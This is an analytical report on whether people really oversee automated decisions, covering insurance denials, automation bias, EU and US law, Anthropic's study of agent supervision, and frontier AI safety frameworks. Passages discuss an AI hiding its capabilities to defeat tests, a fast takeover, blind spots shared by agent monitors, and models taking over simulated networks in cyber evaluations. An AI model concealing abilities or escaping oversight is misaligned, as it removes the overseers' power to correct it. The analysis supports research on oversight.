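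The lawsuit also shows how little people could tell about how Cigna had reviewed their claims. A letter with a doctor's name on it looks much the same however long the doctor spent on the case. One plaintiff, whose claim Cigna had refused in February 2018, said he learned about PxDx from ProPublica's article five years later. Three others sued over PxDx but then could not dispute Cigna's evidence that their insurance claims had never gone through it. The court let those three continue only with their legal claims for unpaid benefits.

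Cigna had been using PxDx for more than a decade before the press described it. Its executives had wondered whether such quick denials were legal, and its lawyers had approved them. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The company therefore had the figure that would have alerted a regulator, but regulators learned of it from journalists. According to ProPublica, Representative Rodgers later wrote to Cigna that PxDx might be leaving policyholders to pay for care that their insurance should cover.

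### Laws that require a clinician

California already allowed only a licensed clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and Cigna claimed to have met that rule. *SB 1120* (2024) is more specific. It requires the clinician to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the circumstances of the case, and it bars software of any kind from denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds. The law also covers reviews after treatment.

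Other states set different limits. Nebraska prohibits insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial. According to the American Medical Association, Texas is stricter and bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Arizona's *HB 2175*, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

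RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) reports that seven more states passed laws in 2026 on AI in coverage decisions. Iowa's law, for example, allows AI to do the first review of a request but not to be the sole basis for refusing it.

A "sole basis" rule is the easiest to satisfy on paper. An insurer can say the doctor's approval was a second basis, and without the time records nobody outside the company could disprove it. Arizona's wording would rule out batch signing, but an insurer could still give each doctor too many cases to exercise much judgement. Neither Arizona nor California sets a minimum time for a review.

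Reporting duties may do more to expose a system like PxDx. RISE Health notes that insurers in Washington must now report annually on denials made with AI's help. Maryland requires quarterly reports of all adverse decisions, whether or not AI was involved, and its insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase. Cigna expected 17,800 extra refusals for a single nerve test. Reports like Maryland's could reveal such an increase without requiring agreement on what AI is.

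### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Requiring a proper review helps only if reviewers can tell when the software is wrong. People tend to follow a machine even when available evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call "automation bias."

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested radiologists for this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 breast scans for signs of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

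| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Most experienced | 82% | 46% |

These were trained doctors looking at the actual images, and even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment can't show how many of those errors they would have made without a suggestion, and a system that failed on 12 of 40 scans would be a poor product. But difficult scans alone can't explain so large a gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a similar result for dermatologists, whose accuracy fell when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

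*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes earlier research on recruiters who appeared to be "falling asleep at the wheel" when their AI was good. Experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI, and with a higher-quality one they did worse than inexperienced colleagues. If that holds more widely, better software could make the human check worse.

Call workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were harder to mislead. They decide whether a report of possible neglect or abuse needs an investigation. From August 2016 the county gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from records on the family. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment by working out afterwards what each score should have been.

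The workers changed their decisions once they had the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and they overrode it in many of these cases. This was true even where the software had marked a case for mandatory investigation and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Most of the errors were small, so the study doesn't show how the workers would have coped with a badly broken tool.

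Unlike the Cigna doctors, the call workers had their own information about each case. They had heard the caller's account, which the software didn't have, and they could look at the family's records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that nobody expected the workers to follow the score every time, because risk was only one of the things they had to weigh. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the workers kept real authority because they had their own source of information.

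### When the human review was already poor

The right comparison for an automated system is a human reviewer working under real conditions. The Superior Court of Los Angeles handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, where the alleged debtor hasn't responded. Its lawyers spend about four minutes on each request and have to check more than a dozen legal requirements, which leaves at most 20 seconds per requirement.

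*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the debt collector. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented any judgment, and in 10% the amount should have been lower. People had approved these rulings without AI, but under time pressure that made a real check very difficult.

The researchers then built an AI assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the passages in the file that support its answer. They tested it on 66 law students. Those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those who worked alone. The students had more time and resources than court staff do, so the experiment probably understates how much the assistant could help an overloaded court. It could also understate the temptation to accept the assistant's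 answers without reading them.

The highlighted passages matter because they let the reviewer check the evidence quickly. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which ordinary AI explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while explanations that pointed to verifiable evidence reduced this tendency.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists other measures, such as having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation and give written reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. It also suggests auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. This is similar to the planted errors in the benefits office, but an audit of real cases will find few mistakes if the software makes few.

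Most of these measures take time, and the employer controls how much time reviewers have. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) identifies a weakness in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The law makes developers of high-risk systems responsible for helping users stay aware of automation bias. But some of that bias comes from how an organisation runs the work, and the developer can't stop a client from giving one person 1,000 cases a day.

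### A credit score as the decision

A court can look at how far the outcome depended on the machine instead of how well a person reviewed the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union did this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency.

SCHUFA gives lenders a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

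The outcome of the dispute depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

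Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities had already said that a company can't avoid the word "solely" just by having an employee sign every result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In the SCHUFA ruling, the court also held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

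The judges worried that otherwise the applicant would get no explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't owe one because it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked. In 2025, the court ruled on a mobile phone company's refusal to give someone a contract costing about €10 a month. It held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result.

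A regulator could measure whether a lender draws strongly on a credit score. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 100 have scores below the lender's usual minimum. If the lender refuses 97 of the 100, the score practically determines the outcome. If it refuses 60 and lends to the other 40 after reading their payslips and bank statements, the score is one piece of evidence among several. Employees may have signed all 1,000 decisions in both cases.

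A drawback of this test is that careful employees might also refuse 97 of the 100 if the score were very accurate, just as the benefits officers who changed only two recommendations might have caught every error. The ruling gives the applicant a right to an explanation either way, but someone measuring displacement would have to combine the refusal rate with a test of whether the employees notice bad scores.

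In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list when companies may use automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. The new text would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The change, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, would make automated lending easier to justify. But it would keep the word "solely", so courts would still need the SCHUFA test to tell which decisions are solely automated.

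### Can exempt tasks add up to a role?

The AI Act regulates systems instead of individual decisions. It treats AI as high-risk if its purpose is, for example, to assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or evaluate eligibility for public benefits. Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk because they don't materially influence the outcome. A system can qualify if it does one of the following:

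- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment, for instance by translating or indexing files

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, health or behaviour.

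Each exemption is reasonable by itself, since software that sorts letters into folders doesn't need a full safety assessment. But an office could use five such tools on one benefits claim: one to sort the documents, one to copy the income figures into a form, one to remove duplicates, one to translate foreign payslips and one to find the passages that seem relevant. The officer then reads the tools' output and decides.

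If each tool handles 98% of files correctly and their errors are independent, all five will be right on only about 90% of files. The officer gets faulty information about roughly one claim in ten, though each tool causes only a small part of the problem. Like the workers in Demirer and colleagues' chains, the officer checks only the end of a sequence. An officer who no longer opens the original documents has little basis for disagreeing with the tools, even though the tools haven't decided anything.

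A tool that recommended whether to pay would fall outside the exception and under the high-risk rules, because it would be evaluating the claimant. A regulator could also argue that a tool materially influences the outcome if it copies the wrong income figure. Exempt tools could therefore take over most of an officer's working hours, but they could not lawfully make the final assessment.

A role can still lose most of its content that way. The developer assesses each system by its intended purpose, and if five companies supply the five tools, none of them has to consider the combination. Only the office that uses the tools can do that. It could record how often officers open an original document before deciding. If that number fell towards zero, the officers' role would have become much like that of Cigna's medical directors, even though no tool had crossed a legal threshold.

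### California's conditions for human involvement

California's privacy agency has tried to define a real human decision directly. Under rules that it completed in 2025, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing, jobs or health care, will have to tell people about it and in many cases let them opt out. Businesses already using such technology must comply by January 2027. The rules apply if the technology replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it. To stay outside them, a business needs a human reviewer who

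1. knows how to interpret the technology's output,
2. analyses that output and any other information relevant to the decision, and
3. has the authority to change the decision.

The second condition would rule out anything like batch signing. An earlier draft would also have covered tools that only helped a person decide, if their output was a key factor in the decision. The agency dropped that provision after businesses objected that it would cover too much ordinary software.

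The narrower version can give a different answer from the SCHUFA ruling. Suppose a lender's employees read each applicant's payslips alongside the score but still refuse 97 of the 100 people with low scores. In California, these would probably count as human decisions because of the employees' work, but in Europe the score could still count as an automated decision because the result depends on it so heavily.

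| Rule | How it identifies a human decision | Is a signature after a few seconds enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska, health insurance | AI was not the sole basis | Arguably |
| Arizona, health insurance | A doctor reviewed the denial individually and used independent judgement | No |
| California, privacy rules | The reviewer understood the output, analysed it with other information and could change the result | No |
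| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | The outcome did not draw strongly on an automated score | No, if the signature nearly always follows the score |

California's conditions are better checked by inspection, because an investigator can interview reviewers and look at which files they opened. Statistics work better for the European test, which needs only the scores and the outcomes. A company could fake compliance with California's conditions by training its staff to open files they don't read. Faking the European test would be harder, because the company would have to lend money to people it would rather refuse.

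### Counting decisions on online platforms

The EU's DSA Transparency Database, which covers content moderation, is the largest attempt so far to count decisions by who made them. Platforms report in one field whether software detected the content and in another whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. Separating detection from decision is useful because software can find a post that a person then judges.

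In the six months to early September 2026, platforms marked 43% of decisions as fully automated. That is about 1.6 billion decisions, or roughly 9 million a day, a count that surveys of jobs or tasks could not produce.

Platforms sometimes mislabel their decisions, and the categories are broad. "Partially automated" could describe a moderator who studies a post for five minutes after software flags it, or one who approves a hundred removals with a click. The form has no field for how long the person took. Platforms report only restrictions, so the database leaves out every decision to keep a post online, including those that software made.

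The arithmetic that exposed PxDx could also test the labels. The other 57% of decisions come to about 2.2 billion. If a person had spent 30 seconds on each, the work would have taken 18 million hours, enough to occupy about 20,000 full-time moderators for the six months. At Cigna's 1.2 seconds per decision, about 800 would have been enough. The largest platforms have to publish how many people they employ on moderation in the EU's languages, so a regulator could divide a platform's claimed human decisions by its moderators' working hours.

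The result would need careful reading, because one person can lawfully remove thousands of identical copies of a video with a single judgement, and each removal has its own statement. But a platform that claimed millions of human decisions with only a few dozen moderators would have to explain how they made so many.

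## Anthropic's workforce in 2026: agent hours, staff numbers and time to check

Working hours also limit how much of an AI agent's output people can check. Researchers at Anthropic estimated that an engineer or researcher at the company would need 424 hours to read everything their agents wrote in a week, far more than the 168 hours a week contains.

The estimate comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers combined employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, calendars, internal messages, interviewers' scorecards for new hires, and long interviews with 17 employees. For an earlier study, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about AI at work.

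Anthropic was studying itself, and it sells the product whose effects it measured. It released totals and charts but no raw data, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, shortly before an expected stock market listing. The claim that Claude can do junior engineers' work is good advertising for Claude, although some of the findings are unflattering, such as Anthropic's admission that none of its measures to protect its staff help the juniors it no longer hires.

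### More staff, a smaller share of juniors

*The Missing Junior* (Token Runner, 2026) quotes many of the study's figures word for word, and *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives others.

| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | about a third as many a year before | more than 3,500 |
| Juniors among technical hires | 27% in early 2025 | 9% in mid-2026 |
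| Juniors among technical staff | 21% in early 2025 | 14% in mid-2026 |
| Agent hours for each employee hour | below 1 until spring 2026 | 6 in August 2026 |
| Code commits per engineer (saved changes to the code) | 1 (starting level, December 2025) | about 5 |

The figures for junior hires are percentages, so they don't show that Anthropic hired fewer juniors. If a company makes 100 technical hires one year and 300 the next, and the junior share falls from 27% to 9%, it hires 27 juniors in both years.

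The number of junior staff may even have grown. Suppose a company triples from 1,000 people to 3,000 while its technical staff fall from 61% to 56% of the total, roughly as happened at Anthropic. If juniors go from 21% to 14% of the technical staff, their number still rises from about 128 to 235. Had their share stayed at 21%, there would have been about 353. A count of roles would show the 107 additional juniors but not the 118 jobs the company never created. A law requiring employers to report posts they had chosen not to refill could miss those jobs too, because nobody had ever held them.

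AI is a plausible cause of the change. In an April survey, roughly one in three managers of machine learning teams said AI had led them to hire fewer people, as did about one in five managers of software teams. The share of juniors among non-technical hires barely changed, according to 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. If Anthropic had come to prefer experienced people in general, that share would probably have fallen too.

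Advertisements for junior technical posts dropped sharply from December 2025, and by January managers in the core technical teams were discussing the decline in demand. One employee said that Claude's help for performance engineers, who make software run faster, had "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". The public learned of the drop some ten months later, in October. That delay was short compared with most earlier automation, but outsiders found out only because Anthropic chose to publish its own records.

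Roles also changed without disappearing, and a payroll count would not record these changes as displacement. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a design team that wrote short texts for Anthropic's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page. In spring 2026, the team began using AI to write them, then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025.

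### What counts as an agent hour

The ratio of six to one covers only interactive agents, which an employee starts and directs. The researchers added up the running time of these agents and any helper agents they started, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. They divided the total by the number of employees multiplied by 40 hours a week. In the research teams alone, the ratio was 19 to one, according to 박정환.

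Quiroz-Gutierrez says agents overtook people in March 2026, while Bot Mutiny says it happened in May. The dates may refer to different counts, since 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* explains that the March figure also includes agents running on their own.

Agent hours measure how long agents run, not how much human work they replace. An employee who keeps six agents running at once all week produces a ratio of six, whether the agents are rebuilding a payment system or repeatedly failing the same test. The ratio also assumes a 40-hour week, and would be 4.8 if staff worked 50 hours.

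Waiting could matter more, because agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person. If the six agent hours per employee hour include the shorter waits, and those waits made up 80% of the total, agents were running for only 1.2 of the six hours. Agent hours are good evidence that agent use grew very quickly, but weak evidence of how much work moved to agents.

### Five times as many commits

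More commits could reflect a growing business. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not, dating adoption from an engineer's first month with at least five agent sessions. They compared each engineer's output with that person's earlier output and with colleagues' output in the same month. This controls for lasting differences between people and for changes that affected the whole company.

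Output rose significantly after engineers adopted agents. But Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that adoption was not random. An engineer might, for example, start using agents at the beginning of a large project, when they would have written more code anyway. They also warn that more code is not necessarily better.

To assess quality, they compared code that agents had written with code that the same person had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. The two were about equally likely to be deleted or reverted within 90 days. This is reassuring about obvious faults, but somebody has to find a fault before removing it, so code that nobody examined could also pass this test.

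### 424 hours of reading

The reading estimate starts from the number of tokens that agents produce. A token is a short piece of text, and the researchers counted each one as 0.75 of a word. They assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute, or 15,000 an hour:

hours of reading = tokens × 0.75 ÷ 15,000

An hour therefore covers 20,000 tokens. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the results by department. The word counts below follow from the assumed reading speed.

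| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 6.4 million |

For engineers and researchers, the conclusion holds even if the assumptions change a lot. Someone who read twice as fast would still need 212 hours. If only a tenth of the output were worth a person's attention, reading it would take 42 hours, slightly more than a full working week. The assumptions matter much more in marketing, where reading a tenth of the output would take just over an hour.

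The estimate doesn't equal the time that proper checking would take. Agents produce a lot of text that nobody needs to read, including abandoned drafts and routine commands. But 250 words a minute is a speed for ordinary prose, and a careful reviewer reads code or a contract more slowly. The reviewer may also have to open the documents that the agent used. A finance employee who reads every word of an agent's forecast can still miss that it left out a large contract.

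A manager of ten people doesn't check all 400 hours of their work each week, but that doesn't mean the team is out of control. The manager relies on staff who know their jobs, worry about their reputations and speak up when something looks wrong. Agents may do some of this, but copies of one model can share a blind spot, so the same mistake may appear in hundreds of places.

Reading time also counts every word equally, whether it is in a spelling correction to an internal note or a command that deletes customer records. An employer could keep good control with very little reading if people checked the few actions that could do serious harm and were able to undo the rest.

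Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring more directly how well people can oversee agents' actions and intervene in them. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, which would address part of the problem with self-study. Reading time is still useful as a limit because it shows that Anthropic's engineers can't be reading most of what their agents write, so any control they have must come from something else.

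### Managing agents with more agents

Employees responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as monitoring chains of agents and building tools to see what agents are doing. Some have one agent review another's output. Others use an agent to sort the requests that agents send to people. Office staff have personal agents that turn their messages into to-do lists and brief them before meetings.

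Meta-work rose from 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny wrongly describes the 22% as a share of employees' time. The figure is rough because an automated classifier produced it from 2,000 one-line chat summaries.

Requests are hard to sort because the agents are bad at showing which ones are urgent. An engineer quoted by Hochstein, who writes about software failures, compared them to children who sound as anxious when they need help with a juice box as when they are bleeding. Hochstein connects this to an older finding in safety research that people work well with automation only if it can tell what they are doing and when to interrupt them.

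How much control these substitutes preserve depends on how they select work for people to see. Suppose an engineer's agents make 200 changes in a week, five of them harmful, and the engineer has time to examine 20. Picking those 20 at random gives a 41% chance of finding at least one harmful change, and on average 4.5 of the five get through. Random checks would reveal a recurring problem within a few weeks but would rarely stop a particular mistake.

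A second agent can examine all 200 changes. If it catches 80% of harmful changes, only one of the five gets through on average. But if three of the five come from a misunderstanding that both agents share, the second agent catches at most two, and the engineer may not check the other three because the agent reported no problems with them. The engineer could measure how many harmful changes the second agent misses by planting known faults, as in the benefits office, including some that the model is likely to overlook.

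### Agents waiting for people

Agents spend 80% of session time waiting for someone to respond, which gives people a chance to intervene. This suggests that people are still in control, but the figure excludes agents that run without supervision, which offer fewer such chances.

But the time an agent spends waiting for a person doesn't show how much attention the person then gives it. If one employee supervises ten agents for five minutes each in turn, and another supervises 50 agents for one minute each, both get back to the first agent after 50 minutes. An agent that works for ten of those minutes waits for 80% of the time in either case, but the second employee gives it a fifth of the attention. Claims at Cigna also waited for a doctor, who then signed them in seconds.

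In an August 2026 paper that EconoTimes describes in *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people may pay less attention when an agent keeps asking for approval, which can weaken the check. They also warn, as Bainbridge did, that long periods of automation may erode the skills supervisors need.

Waiting also looks like waste, so a company has a reason to reduce it. It could employ more people to respond or let agents do more before they stop. The second option is usually cheaper, and it accounts for most of the saving in Demirer and colleagues' model. One Anthropic employee spoke of "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. If an agent's idle hour costs almost nothing, the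 company has little reason to give up a check to avoid it.

### Who makes the decisions in a session

Counting who makes each decision measures control more directly than timing the waits. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counted decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by customers, from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and assigned each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning, such as choosing an approach or deciding when the work is finished, from execution, such as choosing which files to change. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

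Those averages could describe a session in which the user makes seven of ten planning decisions and eight of 40 execution decisions. The user would then make most of the planning decisions but only 30% of all decisions. Some execution decisions are also important. For example, a user may decide to build a customer database while Claude chooses how to store the passwords, and a poor choice there could do more damage than a poor plan.

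A typical session has about four rounds. In each round, Claude takes around ten actions and writes an average of 2,400 words, which would take almost ten minutes to read at the speed Wilmers and colleagues assumed. Claude does more between prompts when the user knows the subject well. It took about five actions per prompt for novices and 12 for experts, and wrote five times as much for experts.

Delegating more doesn't always mean having less control. Experts gave Claude more to do and were also better at recovering when something went wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' ended in verified success, compared with 4% of the novices'. Claude rated both the users' expertise and the outcomes from the transcripts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

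### Companies that only buy the AI

Anthropic is an unusual employer because it builds the technology, has early access to it and attracts people who want to use it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) looks at ordinary customers through 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for variety, so the interviews can't give a rate for the whole economy.

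The interviews show few layoffs but less hiring, much like the payroll research on young workers. Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, and only two had cut posts and dismissed the people in them, according to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Nine had cut outside contractors in areas such as software development, customer service and legal advice. Faisal notes that contractors abroad were among the first to lose work. They were never on the American companies' payrolls, so a count of roles there would miss the loss.

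Some task displacement was hidden even from employers. One executive found that staff were concealing how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week they saved walking their dogs. Staff had little reason to be open about it, since 55% of the uses with a clear benefit raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while 7% directly helped employees. Laws that rely on employers to report automation would miss tasks that workers automate in secret, though the AI provider's usage records might include them.

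Checking had also become a burden on colleagues. Employees described the "Claude grenade", when someone generates pages of text in seconds and leaves others to work out what it means. One person told colleagues not to expect anyone to read their AI emails. The problem also exists outside Anthropic, although nobody has measured it there in hours. At another company, the chief investment officer discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions.

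The move into supervision also appears outside Anthropic. In April 2026, a working group on generative AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on over 20 companies in four groups of industries. According to EconoTimes, workers at these companies did less manual operation and more supervision of automated systems. The working group found no consistent change in the skills these jobs required, whereas hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly wanted judgement and autonomy. Supervision can evidently be expert work in one company and simple monitoring in another, as Autor and Thompson's comparison of the two kinds of clerk would suggest.

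These studies show a change inside companies that is not yet clear in national figures. According to Fortune (2026), McCrory, who worked on both Anthropic studies, wrote in July that AI still had no significant impact on the American labour market.

The decline in junior hiring could affect oversight later, because today's reviewers learned to spot mistakes partly by doing the work themselves. Hochstein warns that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of senior engineers. Some law firms in the customer study have a partial solution. Claude now writes some first drafts that junior lawyers used to write, so juniors and senior lawyers review those drafts together. Juniors get practice judging drafts but not writing them, and the reviews take up senior lawyers' time.

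## AI safety thresholds: tracking jumps in capability

Payroll records and staff surveys describe work that AI has already taken over. Some AI safety researchers think only capability tests could give enough warning of the AI they fear most, because it might never take over many jobs.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that once an AI is good enough at designing AI, it can improve itself, and each improvement can make the next one easier. He thought the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it might take only hours or days, which could let the leading project take control of the world. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had similarly argued in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson that one team's system could overtake everyone else soon after it learned to improve itself. Hanson expected many projects to advance together.

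Employment figures could look normal the day before such a takeover, even if AI companies had already automated most of their own research, because those companies employ so few people. Anthropic's roughly 3,500 employees make up about 0.002% of American payroll jobs. In gradual disempowerment, people would lose many tasks and jobs before they lost control, so counting those losses could still help.

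Bostrom also described how an AI with its own aims might undermine capability tests by behaving well, or hiding what it could do, until nobody could stop it. Even without deception, a test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Seven of the policies covered how to get a model to perform at its best in a test.

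### What crossing a threshold triggers

Companies set capability thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. The three best-known frameworks differ in what happens when a model reaches a threshold.

| Developer | Levels | What reaching a level triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | AI Safety Levels | Stronger protections, or a pause if they aren't ready |
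| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Thresholds with more flexible responses | Risk reports and safety plans, with no promise to pause alone |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | A safety case that an internal body must approve before broad release |

A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

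Companies often act before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI wrote of its then unreleased GPT-6 Astra that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", and it stepped up tests of its safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic had strengthened protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Acting on doubt is sensible when tests are imprecise, but the company must then judge how much doubt justifies action.

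Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026 and says it has added "tracked capability levels" in certain areas (Google DeepMind, 2025, page since updated). According to ConductAtlas's summary, the company admits that some of its monitoring tools are still in development. An independent review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but criticised the framework for its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

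### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy had the firmest trigger. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026 and, according to Firstpost, said it was dropping the commitment to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

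The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and rules for publishing risk reports, including external review. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's list shows three more versions by 26 May.

Semafor reports that one executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A pause by one company might let a less careful one take the lead. But competition was predictable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would hurt the company. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

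Eight of the 12 policies in METR's comparison, including Anthropic's, had conditions for halting development. Anthropic's competitors face the same pressure to drop those conditions, as Kulveit and colleagues expected of costly restrictions in general. A law that bound every developer in a country would remove domestic competition as a reason to drop them.

Still, because the threshold was written down, anyone could compare the old policy with the new one, and critics did so within days. By contrast, Australians needed years to establish what officials had known about Robodebt.

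### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, provides the clearest example of a threshold being crossed. It tests models on "cyber ranges", or simulated computer networks, and records whether a model can take one over without human help.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. A newer version of the model then doubled the success rate, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

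The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy has stronger protections and no planted way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

| Range | Model | Runs in which the model took over the network |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
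| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra's. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

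The tests leave out much of what protects a real company. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

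The institute said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met the Critical threshold. The support is stronger for the second part of OpenAI's definition, since Zero Energy is a well-protected target. A simulation can't show that a model would succeed against many real critical systems. The outside evaluator Irregular found large gains on real software and hardware, but also limits. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the top category, "Elite".

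OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical and released it about two weeks before the institute published its results. The threshold therefore set conditions for release instead of preventing it. Before releasing the first Astra, OpenAI trained it to resist attempts to get round its rules. In tests of this, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It didn't refuse the other 8.5%, so safety also depends on how well OpenAI monitors accounts and restricts risky users.

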